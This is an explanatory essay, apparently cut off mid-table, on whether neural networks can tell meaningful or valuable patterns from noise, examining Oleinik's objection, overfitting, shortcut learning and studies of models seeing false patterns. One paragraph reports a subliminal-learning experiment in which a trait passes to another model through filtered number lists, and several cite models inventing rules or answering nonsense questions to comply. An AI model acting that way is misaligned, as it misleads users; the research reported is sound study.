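# Whether neural networks can judge which patterns are meaningful and valuable, and what this means for creative work

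## The objection and what it assumes

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple units, called neurons, joined by connections of adjustable strength. It learns by changing those strengths until its outputs fit the examples it is given. Neural networks write stories, compose music and propose research ideas. A common objection is that they cannot be fully creative, because they find patterns but cannot tell which ones are meaningful or valuable. A pattern here is any regularity in data that lets a learner predict one part from another, such as the rhyme scheme of a sonnet or detective novelists' habit of saving the confession for the end.

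The sociologist Anton Oleinik made a scholarly case for the objection in *What are neural networks not good at?*, a 2019 article in the journal *Big Data & Society*. He argued that neural networks are worse than people at three things creative work requires: interpreting symbols, coordinating with others, and predicting changes that past data do not contain. He borrowed the sociologist Alain Touraine's distinction between an Actor, who follows the script, and a Subject, who rewrites it. In his view, a machine built on neural networks may be a good Actor without being a Subject.

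### Oleinik's argument

Oleinik traces all this to regression, which fits a line or curve to data points and uses it to make predictions. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a function such as the sigmoid, f(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A neuron that uses the sigmoid has the same form as a logistic regression. Oleinik argues that adding neurons and layers does not reduce the dependence on regression. In his view, because regression assumes that the relations in its training data will continue to hold, it can only extrapolate, whereas creativity needs new patterns to emerge. His example is the financial crisis of 2008, which sophisticated forecasting models failed to predict.

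Oleinik's own introduction contains a reason to doubt the step from the single neuron to the whole network. No linear model can compute the logical operation XOR, which is true only when its two inputs differ. A small network can compute it with three neurons. One detects that at least one input is true, another detects that both are, and the third fires when the first condition holds but the second doesn't. So a limit on one regression doesn't prove a limit on many regressions wired together. This doesn't show that a network can foresee a pattern without precedent, only that a neuron's resemblance to a regression doesn't settle the matter.

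His second line of thought, about similarity, matters most for the objection. Metaphor links things from different domains that are alike in some respect, and Oleinik considers this kind of thinking part of creativity in the sciences as well as the arts. Mining large collections of data turns up a great number of similarities, many of them accidental, so one has to tell valid similarities from apparent ones. Oleinik quotes the critic Dan McQuillan, who compared machine learning with paranoia because both find meaning in coincidence.

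He proposes two solutions. The first relies on the Thomas theorem from sociology, which holds that situations people define as real are real in their consequences. A connection that only one person sees may be a delusion, but it is more likely to be valid and valuable if it makes sense to many people. He concludes that networks can help draw up a "long list" of candidate metaphors, but people will still have to negotiate with one another to pick the short list.

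The second way out is to classify things by their function. Oleinik cites word2vec, a method from Google that turns each word into a list of numbers based on the words around it, and that can complete the analogy "Madrid is to Spain as ___ is to France". He accepts that finding valid metaphors this way takes very little human input, and so concedes that the machine can do some of the short-listing. The first way out also has a problem, because counting how many people find a connection sensible still measures frequency. It counts judgements instead of occurrences in a text, and a machine can in principle learn from records of such judgements.

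The article's date also matters, because Oleinik's account of how machines read symbols is mostly about topic models and word counts. A topic model sorts the words of a collection into groups that turn up together more often than they would by chance. The analyst has to fix the number of groups beforehand and interpret them afterwards, which one critic likened to reading tea leaves. The word-count method estimates the probability that a text conveys an idea *y* given that it contains a word *x*, which is P(*y* | *x*) = P(*x*, *y*) / P(*x*). For example, a text that contains "pleasure" and "sex" is probably about sexuality. Oleinik points out that this method would miss the hint in Jane Austen's remark that to be fond of dancing was a step towards falling in love. He is right about word counts, and the example is good evidence about the tools of its time. But neither method is in itself a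 neural network, and neither resembles today's large language models (LLMs), networks that take in long passages and compute how each word bears on the others, so we can infer little about them from the Austen example.

### The press version and the four premises

In *3 reasons why AI will never match human creativity*, written for the business magazine Fast Company, Schwab reports on Oleinik's article but makes its claim much stronger. In her account, patterns appear meaningful to an algorithm "based purely on how prevalent they are in the data", so networks cannot distinguish the patterns that matter from those that do not. Oleinik does not claim this. He writes that developers can train networks "to detect and appreciate novel patterns", and that the difficulty is in finding out whether a novel pattern is also valuable. Even the topic models he criticises look for departures from chance,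 which is different from raw prevalence. The headline's "never" is also stronger than his conclusion, which says that machines underperform "at least at this stage" and leaves open whether they can catch up.

The hard version of the objection is the one that spread. A digest on the trade site RightsTech, *Can artificial intelligence ever be truly creative?*, reduced it to two sentences: networks cannot tell which pattern is more meaningful, and they cannot predict value because society decides it. Others have applied the same idea to language models. Persuasion's *Why AI Will Never Rival Human Creativity* contrasts a program that picks the most likely next word with artists, who make unlikely choices that look like mistakes. Davies, in *Why AI cannot innovate*, argues that a computer can only reproduce what is popular or choose at random. If it chose at random, he argues, it could no more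 find the good results than a reader could find *Macbeth* among the trillions of gibberish manuscripts that a monkey at a typewriter would also produce. A reply beneath his essay mentions AlphaGo, which picked out good moves in the board game Go from countless useless ones. This is a fair counterexample to the claim that no computer can select, but it is less help with stories, because no rule determines which story is better in the way that the rules of Go determine who has won.

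Put in order, the argument has four premises:

1. A network treats a pattern as meaningful according to how often it occurs.
2. Frequency does not show whether a pattern matters.
3. Social groups settle value by negotiation, and a network takes no part in it.
4. Creative work needs a judge of value while the work is still under way.

Only the press version includes premise 1. Oleinik's paper supports premise 2, though he does not state it in these words. He notes that word sequences such as "please turn" and "turn your" occur in texts without meaning anything by themselves, and his distinction between valid and apparent similarity presupposes something like it.

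Premise 3 is Oleinik's own, though he takes its first half from the philosopher Margaret Boden, who wrote in 1999 that value is negotiated by social groups, not found by science. Oleinik adds "or arts" after "science" when he quotes her. He puts the second half more mildly than it is worded in the premise, saying that networks underperform in social action, while Schwab says they ignore outside context altogether. A philosopher writing in MIT Technology Review makes a related point about the composer Arnold Schoenberg. In this philosopher's view, people count Schoenberg as an innovator because they could see in his new method of composing a vision of what the world should be, not merely because the method was new.

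Schwab comes close to stating premise 4 when she calls the ability to tell meaningful patterns from meaningless ones a foundational element of creativity. Oleinik needs only a weaker premise. His short list requires a judge, but the judge may be a group of people who evaluate the output after the machine has finished.

The premises form two separate arguments. Premises 1 and 2 together imply that a network cannot identify which patterns are meaningful. Premise 3 implies that it cannot identify which are valuable, and this argument does not depend on premise 1. Both arguments need premise 4 to reach the conclusion about creativity. Rebutting the objection therefore requires refuting both arguments or rejecting premise 4, but people often refute only the crude claim about frequency.

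### Producing and choosing

Premise 4 draws on an old idea of what creative work is. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) defines creativity as the ability to generate ideas that are novel and valuable, and Boden's essay *Creativity in a nutshell* adds that they must be surprising. A novel idea may be new to the person who has it or new in history. Boden uses "valuable" broadly, to include interesting, useful, beautiful and richly complex. It helps to separate value from interest. Value is the worth of a work or idea by the standards of the people it is for. Interest is what makes a pattern worth a learner's attention, and a pattern can be very interesting even if nobody values the result.

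Boden argues that a computer can easily combine familiar concepts "until kingdom come", but that it is hard to generate and prune the combinations so that many of them are worth having. Her example is JAPE, a program from the 1990s that made punning riddles (a depressed train is a "low-comotive"). JAPE could draw on a network of over 30,000 word entries, but its programmers also had to do the judging in advance, by writing rules that defined which items were appropriate for each type of joke.

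The mathematician Henri Poincaré had described the same division a century earlier. In a passage that Bayesian Spectacles' *Henri Poincaré* reprints, he argues that anyone can make new combinations of known mathematical entities, but that the possible combinations are infinite and mostly without interest. To create is to make the useful few, and he concludes that "Invention is discernment, choice." In the continuation, which The Marginalian (2012) quotes, Poincaré says that choice is perhaps not quite the word, because it suggests a buyer going through samples one after another, and a lifetime would be too short for that. He says the sterile combinations never enter the inventor's mind, so the inventor is more like an examiner in a second round who sees only the candidates who passed the first. If that is right, much of the selection happens while the combinations are being produced, and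 a creative system may not have a separate judge that an observer could identify.

The philosopher Matthew Elton gives the strongest case for premise 4 in *Towards Artificial Creativity* (1993). He divides creative work into generation and evaluation, and holds that generation without evaluation cannot count as creative, however good the product. He imagines a tone-deaf Bach who experiments on listeners to work out a theory of what makes good music, rolls dice to decide whatever the theory leaves open, and passes off the results as compositions. The music would be as good as the real Bach's, but in Elton's view this Bach would not be musically creative, because he exercised no musical judgement. The musician Brian Eno is at the other extreme. He used unreliable equipment and chance procedures, and estimated that he made a hundred times as much music as he released. His art lay largely in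 building these partly random methods and choosing among the results.

Elton also asks that the standards of evaluation change over time. He discusses a program by the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird that improvised jazz bass lines by choosing at random among notes that fixed rules allowed. The program would not notice or get bored if it played the same line twice. Johnson-Laird had done the real evaluation beforehand, when he wrote and revised the rules. But Elton admits that a skilled jazz player, who has no time to weigh each note, probably works in much the same way. A person may thus do the judging long before playing a particular piece, and by including the words "while the work is still under way", premise 4 requires more than some human performers manage.

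Premises 3 and 4 are also in tension. Boden agrees that identifying an idea as creative takes "socially generated judgments", and that the criteria are fairly stable in science and much less so in art and fashion. She also recalls that van Gogh sold one painting in his lifetime. The public's verdict came too late to guide his work, so he had to rely on his own estimate of what was good. If society alone settles value, then human artists too have to work before it is settled. They need an estimate that tends to be right, and taking part in the negotiation may be one way among several of acquiring it. Whether a machine can acquire it from the record of past verdicts is the open question in premise 3.

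### How networks learn, and how researchers test their judgement

Training begins with a network whose connection strengths, or weights, are random. The program runs an example through the network, and a formula called the loss measures how far the output is from the right answer. A procedure called backpropagation then works out how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and the program nudges every weight in the direction that lowers it. The program repeats these steps millions of times or more. Researchers test the network on held-out data, examples kept out of training, to check that it has learned something general rather than memorised its examples.

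A language model's first and longest training stage is pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. The loss for each piece is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies in each context, so premise 1 is partly true. But Davies is wrong to describe the process as scanning the internet and tallying which words came next. Most long passages occur only once, so there is nothing to tally, and the model has to generalise from passages that are alike in some relevant way. The model also doesn't have to output the most likely word, as programs often draw from the less likely ones too.

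Pre-training doesn't use anyone's opinion of whether a text is good. Developers add opinions through preference data, which are records of people's choices between two outputs. Typically a person sees two answers to the same request, or two versions of a story, and marks the better one. Votes on public websites can serve the same purpose.

Developers use such records to train a reward model, a network that scores outputs. They adjust its weights so that the outputs people chose score higher than those they rejected. They can then use the score to train another model, or to pick the best of several drafts. Elton's tone-deaf Bach also built his theory from listeners' reactions, but he kept every piece he produced with his dice. Elton says that we might restore his standing as a creative musician if he had discarded some.

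An LLM judge is simpler. A researcher gives a general-purpose language model two works, asks in ordinary words which is better, perhaps with a list of criteria, and records the answer. The model needs no training on preferences for the specific task, though most such models have already had some training on people's preferences in general. The wording of the request can change the answer.

Researchers commonly measure either kind of judge by its pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which it picks the item that people preferred. Guessing would give 50%. The highest achievable score is usually below 100%, because people disagree with one another. If two random readers agree on only 70% of pairs of stories, a judge that scores 68% predicts one reader's choice about as well as another reader would. The same score would be poor on pairs where nearly all readers agree.

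## Telling a pattern from noise

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss, so the network learns to give more weight to features of the data that help it predict the right answer. A feature can occur everywhere without helping, so Premise 1 is wrong to equate how meaningful a network treats a pattern as being with how often the pattern occurs.

### A worked example

Suppose a bookseller trains a simple program to tell favourable book reviews from unfavourable ones. The program learns from 1,000 reviews, half of them favourable, so the odds that a review is favourable start out even. The word "the" occurs in all 1,000, so finding it doesn't change the odds. The word "luminous" occurs in only 40, but 36 of those are favourable, so finding it raises the odds to 36 to 4, or 9 to 1. The watermark of a publisher that mostly passes on praise appears on 300 reviews, 285 of them favourable,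 so finding it raises the odds to 285 to 15, or 19 to 1.

Programs of this kind often use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, so they can add up the evidence from separate clues. Even odds have a log-odds of 0.

| Feature | Reviews that have it | Favourable among them | Log-odds | Average loss using this feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 1,000 | 500 | 0 | 0.693 |
| "luminous" | 40 | 36 | ln 9, about 2.2 | 0.678 |
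| watermark | 300 | 285 | ln 19, about 2.9 | 0.491 |

The last column gives the loss, calculated as −log *p*, for a program whose only information is whether the feature is present. Without any information, a program gives every review a probability of 0.5 and has a loss of 0.693, and the presence of "the" doesn't lower it. The weights in a real network would differ somewhat from these log-odds, because the network also learns from the absence of a feature and has to divide the weight among features that occur together.

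The program gives "the" no weight, and "luminous" is nearly as strong a clue as the watermark although it is much rarer. If premise 1 were true, "the" would get the most weight and "luminous" the least. Frequency still matters, however. "Luminous" can improve the program's guesses about only a few reviews, so it barely lowers the average loss, while the watermark lowers it a great deal. When two clues are equally reliable, training will usually pick up the more common one sooner because it reduces the average loss more.

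The example refutes premise 1 as stated, but it also suggests a better premise. The watermark is the strongest clue in the collection, yet it has no bearing on whether a book is any good. Networks find patterns that help them predict, and these may not be the patterns that matter. A defender of the objection can replace premise 1 with this claim and weaken the objection very little.

### Accidents and held-out tests

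Some clues in a sample are accidents. Suppose that 1,000 words each occur in three of the reviews and have no connection with the verdict. Each word has about a one in eight chance of occurring only in favourable reviews, so about 125 of them will, and about 125 more will occur only in unfavourable ones. All of these words look like perfect clues. If the program gives them large weights, it will do very well on the reviews it learned from, but the words won't help it with new ones. Statisticians call this overfitting. The program has fitted the noise in its sample, which is the variation that does not recur in new data from the same source.

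Developers can detect this problem by testing the program on held-out reviews, which it has not seen in training. If the loss starts to rise on those reviews while it keeps falling on the training reviews, the program has begun to learn accidental patterns. They can stop training at that point, or add a penalty for large weights so that a clue gets a large weight only if it improves many predictions. This partly answers Oleinik's worry about accidental similarities, because people can check whether a similarity recurs instead of negotiating over it.

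Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) made it harder to explain why networks pass such tests. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, they took a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories and replaced the labels with random ones, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck". The pictures no longer predicted the labels, yet the networks fitted the random labels on the training pictures almost perfectly. On new pictures they did no better than chance. The same kinds of network, trained on the true labels, classified most new pictures correctly. Many researchers had supposed that networks generalise because they lack the capacity to memorise their examples. These networks had that capacity, so something else must have led them to general patterns when there were any to find.

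Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, found that networks learn the patterns many pictures share before they memorise false labels, which partly explains how they tell pattern from noise. When the researchers corrupted some of the labels, accuracy on clean held-out pictures first rose and then fell. A plausible reason for this order is that a shared pattern pushes the weights in the same direction for thousands of examples, whereas each false label pushes them in its own direction. Learning shared patterns first helps with noise but not with the watermark, because the watermark is also a shared pattern.

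Later theory has made the random-label result look less strange. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2020), in *Benign overfitting in linear regression*, proved that even a linear model can fit noisy data perfectly and still predict well if it can spread the noise over very many directions that hardly affect its predictions. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that any flexible model, not just a neural network, can behave this way if it can represent almost anything but favours the simpler of the solutions that fit.

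In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure memorisation separately from the learning of general patterns. They trained language models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so the models could retain them only by memorising them. The models could store about 3.6 bits for each adjustable weight. When trained on ordinary text instead, they memorised particular passages until this capacity was full. With still more text, they memorised particular passages less and relied more on general regularities. This suggests that a language model trained on a vast collection is mostly not a store of passages, though it can still reproduce some of them.

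### Clues that work for the wrong reason

A held-out test won't reveal that a network relies on the watermark if the held-out reviews come from the same collection, because they carry the watermark too and it predicts their verdicts just as well. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls a rule a "shortcut" if it succeeds on the usual tests but fails when conditions change. One of its examples is a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. The network had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, partly from a metal marker in the image. Some hospitals had many more pneumonia cases than others, so the marker helped predict pneumonia, just as the watermark predicts verdicts. The researchers discovered this only by testing the network on scans from elsewhere.

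Preference data can mislead a network in the same way. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) describes a training set in which 90% of the answers marked as correct contain an irrelevant date, such as 1947, and none of the rejected answers do. A model could get at least 90% of the pairs right just by choosing the answer with the date. Nobody would deliberately assemble such data for a real product, but records of what people chose contain many features that merely accompany the better answer, and a network can't tell from the records alone which features people cared about.

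Some predictive features are invisible to people. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, altered photographs so slightly that a person would notice nothing, but a trained network would mistake a dog for a cat, for example. They then labelled the altered dog "cat", did the same for the whole training set, and trained a new network on it. To a person, nearly every label looked wrong. Yet in one version, the new network classified 63% of unaltered test pictures correctly, where guessing would have given 10%. The faint patterns that fooled the first network must therefore be real regularities that occur in ordinary pictures of cats and help to identify them.

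A more recent experiment found something similar in language models. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out anything with an obvious meaning, then trained a second copy of the original model on the lists. The second copy named owls as its favourite animal far more often than before. The effect mostly disappeared when the second model came from a different family, so the lists probably carried traces of the first model's weights rather than a general code for owls.

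By the definition used here, these invisible features are patterns, not noise, because they recur in new data. Whether they matter depends on the purpose. For sorting photographs, a trace that reliably marks cats is useful even though nobody can see it. But a story's value depends on the people it is for, so a trace that no reader can perceive can't be what makes the story good, and can at most occur alongside whatever does. The amended premise is therefore more serious for creative work than for many other tasks.

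### Where frequency does count

Premise 1 is most nearly true of a base model, which is a language model that has only been through pre-training. When a program samples words from the model's probabilities, common continuations come up more often than rare ones. Unless the request suggests something different, a story about a lighthouse keeper will tend to resemble other stories about lighthouse keepers. Later training on human choices can strengthen this effect, since raters tend to favour typical text.

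The probability of a text also affects how well language models do tasks that have nothing to do with style. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 decode messages in a simple cipher. The method is the same whatever the message, yet GPT-4 decoded 51% correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and only 13% when it was an improbable one. So there is some truth in Persuasion's complaint about programs that pick the likely next word.

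But instructions can change a model's defaults, because the probabilities it assigns to words depend on everything in the context. A model asked for an unusual sentence therefore works with different probabilities. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) reports a small, informal test in which people and GPT-5 tried to write sentences that were grammatical but as meaningless as possible. GPT-5 did as well as the adults. One of the results was "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins." Base models could write implausible sentences, such as one about a cat barking at a dog, but struggled to write meaningless ones. Still, it is hard to avoid meaning on request without some grasp of which word combinations would have it, and GPT-5 did so although almost nothing in its training text would have looked like this.

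### The comparison with paranoia

Oleinik quotes the comparison with paranoia from McQuillan's *Algorithmic paranoia and the convivial alternative* (2016). Like Oleinik, McQuillan starts from regression, and he points out that an algorithm will find the least bad line through a set of points whether or not any cause connects them. When it weighs hundreds of features at once, nobody can follow how it reached its result, and in that sense McQuillan considers machine learning as irrational as paranoid thought.

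McQuillan's most telling case is SKYNET, a US National Security Agency programme that searched the mobile phone records of 55 million people for al-Qaeda couriers. The analysts used decision trees, not a neural network. They trained the program on six of the seven known couriers and tested it on the seventh. McQuillan points out that even at the lowest error rate on the leaked slides, the program would have marked thousands of innocent people as couriers. He also discusses an experiment in which Google engineers repeatedly fed a network's half-formed interpretations of a picture back into it, until the picture filled with faces inside faces and creatures that were part dog and part pig. He calls this a kind of apophenia, the perception of connections between unrelated things.

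As a general account of machine learning, McQuillan's comparison with paranoia leaves out testing on held-out data. A paranoid person can explain away any failed prediction, perhaps by deciding that the conspirators have changed their plans, whereas a network's developers can measure its failures whatever patterns it has learned. McQuillan describes overfitting as a wiggly line that passes through every dot and predicts the next ones badly, but he doesn't say how much held-out testing, the standard remedy, weakens his analogy. SKYNET is a good example of what happens without an adequate test, because the result for a single held-out courier is very little evidence.

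His point about feedback is harder to answer. A program's predictions can change the data it later learns from, much as a person's suspicions can provoke the hostility that seems to prove them right. If the police patrol the streets a program selects, they will record more crime there, and the next version of the program will learn from those records. Held-out data from the same records will then confirm the prediction.

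McQuillan also takes from the theorist Matteo Pasquinelli the idea that creativity and paranoia both involve perceiving a surplus of meaning. This fits Oleinik's long list of candidate metaphors. An inventor who never saw a false connection would probably miss some real ones. Over-reading is harmful when it goes unchecked, so it matters how prone current language models are to it.

### Random numbers and lopsided evidence

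Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025), in *The Idola Tribus of AI*, gave five models the first five terms of a number series and asked them to explain its regularity in one sentence. All five models got every simple arithmetic series right. For 100 series of random numbers, the researchers counted an answer as a success if it gave a rule that fitted or said the series was random. OpenAI's o3 succeeded on 52%, its o4-mini on 43%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 31%, GPT-4.1 on 8% and Meta's Llama 3.3 on none. The other answers gave rules that didn't fit the numbers. Some of these rules, from o3 and o4-mini, were based on atomic numbers, tarot cards or telephone country codes.

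The models failed partly because the researchers had told them there was a regularity to explain. When the researchers added that a model could answer "random" if it found nothing significant, success on the random series rose to 94% for o3, 97% for o4-mini, 83% for GPT-4.1 and 86% for Llama 3.3. Only Gemini stayed at 30%. For four of the five models, much of the apparent apophenia was compliance with a misleading question. Ishikawa and colleagues didn't test people, so we don't know how many would also have produced a rule when asked for one.

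They used o3 to grade the answers, including its own. Under the first wording, o3 called 28 of the 100 random series random and offered a rule for the other 72. When grading, it rejected 48 of those 72 rules. It had an advantage as grader because the grading request included a description of how the researchers had generated the series. Even so, it could often recognise its own bad rules. In Elton's terms, it could evaluate but had not applied the evaluation to what it generated.

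Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) compared language models with people in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*. They gave three tasks adapted from psychology to nine models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, and to 100 people per task. In one task, the participant reads 39 statements about the behaviour of two animal communities and then picks a teammate from one of them. The larger community has 18 good deeds and 8 bad ones, and the smaller has 9 and 4. The proportion is the same, so the researchers expected an unbiased participant to pick each community half the time. People picked the smaller one 46% of the time, while the models averaged 15% and GPT-5.2 picked it 12% of the time. The gap was smaller in a similar task about investing in two companies, where the figures were 40% for people, 31% for the average model and 43% for GPT-5.2.

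A preference for the larger community needn't involve an illusion, so this result doesn't clearly support premise 1, even though the models seem to prefer whatever they have read more about. Someone who starts with no opinion about either community can estimate the chance of a good deed with Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary good deed and one imaginary bad deed to each record. The proportion of good deeds is the same in both records, but the larger community scores 19/28, about 0.68, and the smaller 10/15, about 0.67, because there is more evidence of the larger community's good behaviour. With only two options, even this tiny difference is enough to justify choosing the larger community every time.

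This explanation doesn't fully account for a control in which Mai and colleagues made the larger group slightly worse, with 16 good deeds to 8 bad against 9 to 4 for the smaller. Laplace's rule now favours the smaller group, but the four models in this control still mostly chose the larger one, GPT-5.2 in 69% of its answers. The quantity of evidence seems to have outweighed the proportion of good deeds, though the proportions were very close, at 67% and 69%. When both groups had 13 statements each and the proportions were clearly different, at 54% and 69%, all four models favoured the better group. The study therefore supports a weak form of premise 1, in which quantity sways a close decision. It doesn't show that quantity would outweigh a substantial difference in quality, because the larger group wasn't substantially worse in any of these controls.

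The models did worse on the third task, where Laplace's reasoning does not justify their answers. Participants read two ambiguous stories, one about a surge of emails around a promotion decision and one about business owners' visits around a rise in prices. They rated how strongly the events were connected from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning "uncertain". People averaged 4.34, the nine models 5.37 and GPT-5.2 6.24. The models did respond to evidence. GPT-5.2's rating fell to 2.55 when the order of events counted against a connection and rose to 6.98 when records directly confirmed it. But it rated the ambiguous version almost as high as the confirmed one. Asking the models to reason step by step helped somewhat, though their average rating was still 11% above people's. This tendency to see connections may not be a problem in writing detective fiction, but it is a weakness in judging whether a connection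 is real.

### Sentences that only sound deep

Another test for false meaning uses sentences that are grammatical and solemn but empty, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", which psychologists call pseudo-profound. In *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 and several smaller models to rate the profoundness of 30 such sentences, along with mundane and motivational ones, from 1 to 5. The models gave the pseudo-profound sentences an average of 3.70, while 198 people in an earlier study gave them 2.56. Only one model, Tk-Instruct, underrated them, and it underrated the motivational sentences too.

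The gap between GPT-4's ratings and people's is real, but people also found some profundity in the empty sentences. Herrera-Berg and colleagues count any rating below 3 as "not profound", although 2 on their scale means "somewhat profound". *Misperceiving Bullshit as Profound Is Associated with Favorable Views of Cruz, Rubio, Trump and Conservatism* reports that people in another sample gave sentences of this kind an average of 2.66. GPT-4 also rated every kind of sentence highly, even mundane ones, and put the three kinds in the same order as people did. Its scores for the empty sentences fell to about the human level when the researchers first showed it a few rated examples, so much of its error lay in how it used the scale. Llama 2 gave higher ratings after further training on human preferences, which suggests that such training can make a model more likely to rate sentences as profound.

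These models are old now. *Can AI be profound*, a later student project published by the Australian Mathematical Sciences Institute, examined the internal states of Meta's Llama 3 instead of asking it for ratings. Finn Charlotte Thomas ran 600 sentences through the model, a third of them profound literary quotations, a third pseudo-profound and a third mundane, and trained a classifier on the internal states. The classifier told the three kinds apart with 98% accuracy. But the main difference among the states was how concrete or abstract the words were, which put the profound and pseudo-profound sentences close together. Thomas concludes that the model has learned what profundity sounds like without learning what it is. The result doesn't settle whether that is true. To reach 98%, the classifier must have separated most of the real quotations from the fakes, so the internal states contain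 information that distinguishes them. That information may be about style rather than profundity, though, because literary quotations also differ in style from the output of a nonsense generator.

BullshitBench, a test by Peter Gostev published by Arena, a company that ranks language models, checks whether newer models object to nonsense. Its 100 questions use real terms from software, finance, law, medicine or physics but make no sense. Three LLM judges decide whether the model clearly objects to each question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 objected to 91% of them, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 to 78%, GPT-5.4 to 48%, Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37% and GPT-4o-mini to 2%. Letting a model reason for longer didn't reliably help, and it made several families of models worse. Arena suggests that training on reasoning rewards models for solving whatever problem they get, so they spend most of the extra reasoning on finding an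 answer and little on checking whether the question makes sense.

The wide spread shows that neural networks don't inherently accept nonsense, and that developers can largely train the habit out. The exact percentages deserve less trust. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of the three judges, the judges agreed only about 80% of the time, and there are no results for people. All 100 questions are nonsense, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique on a personal website, adds that the scoring conflates noticing that a question is incoherent with declining to help with it. A model that notices the problem but still tries to make something useful of the question will lose marks.

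The opposite mistake, missing the meaning in something that looks like nonsense, matters at least as much for creative work. *Drivel-ology* (2025) tested models in several languages on remarks that seem nonsensical but carry a second meaning, such as a vow to stop procrastinating next week. The models largely failed to grasp the layered meanings, which often depended on culture. Larger models did better on the hardest multiple-choice questions, but size didn't consistently help with classifying the remarks. A model that learned to object to every odd sentence would do better on Arena's questions and worse on those in *Drivel-ology*.

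## Measuring whether a pattern is interesting

Premise 2 is correct that frequency does not show whether a pattern matters. In the bookseller's reviews, the most common word, "the", gave the program no useful information. But the premise supports the objection only if a network has no better measure than frequency. Researchers have proposed several other measures of whether a pattern is worth a learner's attention, and a network's own training provides estimates of some of them.

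### Why rarity and information favour noise

Rarity, the obvious alternative to frequency, also fails to measure whether a pattern is interesting. If someone tosses a coin 1,000 times and writes down the results as ones and zeros, the chance of getting that particular string is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰¹. The string is almost certainly new, but nobody would want to read it.

Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of information measures rarity in bits. An event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, which is the training loss with a different base for the logarithm. Each coin toss carries one bit, so a string of 1,000 tosses carries 1,000 bits. A source that prints only zeros carries none. By this measure, no stream of ones and zeros, even one that encodes a novel, carries more information than coin tosses of the same length. Shannon wanted to know how much capacity a message needs, and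 the ranking is right for that purpose.

Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces the data. A thousand zeros need only a brief instruction to print "0" a thousand times. A thousand coin tosses usually need a program about as long as the sequence itself, because there are so few short programs that fewer than one string in a thousand has a description that saves ten bits or more. So this measure also ranks noise highest. Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, concludes that it is best seen as a measure of randomness. In his example, the need to keep an organism alive determines much of its genome, and the genome's information content reflects what that need leaves open, such as evolutionary accidents that could as easily have gone another way.

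### Logical depth and effective complexity

Bennett, a physicist at IBM, proposed measuring running time instead of length. An object's logical depth is the amount of computation needed to produce it from a description close to the shortest possible. A string of coin tosses is shallow, because its shortest description is more or less the string itself, which a computer can print at once. A string of zeros is shallow too. The second million digits of pi look random, but a short program can produce them by slowly computing pi. They may therefore be deep, though nobody has proved it.

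Bennett defines depth formally by imagining a monkey typing random programs on a keyboard with two keys. *P*(*x*) is the probability that the monkey's program prints *x* and stops, and *P*ₜ(*x*) is the probability that it does so within *t* steps. The object *x* is *t*-deep with *b* bits of confidence if *P*ₜ(*x*) / *P*(*x*) < 2⁻ᵇ. With *b* = 10, quick programs account for less than 1/1,024 of the probability of getting *x*, so a quick origin is very implausible. A fossil is deep in this sense because it contains evidence of a long evolution.

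In a later post, *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), Bennett concedes that proving an object deep takes enormous effort and proving one shallow is impossible. Another drawback of depth as a measure of interest is that copying hardly changes it, so a flask full of bacteria is barely deeper than the single bacterium they came from. By the same reasoning, the thousandth copy of a story is as deep as the first, even for a reader who knows it by heart.

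Gell-Mann and Lloyd (2003), in *Effective Complexity*, kept description length but applied it only to an object's regularities, which they separate from its incidental features. They define effective complexity as the length of a highly compressed description of those regularities. Coin tosses have no regularities and score zero, while a string of zeros has one very simple regularity and scores close to zero. Separating regularities from incidental features is difficult. The exact slant of the letters in a handwritten note is incidental to its recipient but essential to someone checking for forgery. Gell-Mann and Lloyd accept that the measure depends on context and that someone or something must judge what is important, though the judge need not be human. The measure therefore presupposes some of the judgement that, according to the objection, networks lack.

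### Compression progress and the noisy television

In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber argues that how interesting data are depends on the learner and the moment. A learner that can predict data can store them in fewer bits, because it can give short codes to likely events. Schmidhuber defines interest as the rate at which the learner's code for the data gets shorter, so data are interesting only while the learner is getting better at compressing them.

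Three sequences of 1,000 binary digits show how this works. One is a record of coin tosses, and another is all zeros. In each block of ten digits in the third, three digits vary freely and a rule the learner hasn't encountered before determines the other seven from those three.

| Sequence | Code length before learning | Code length after learning | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits | 0 |
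| All zeros | 12 bits | 12 bits | 0 |
| Unfamiliar rule | 1,000 bits | 300 bits | 700 bits |

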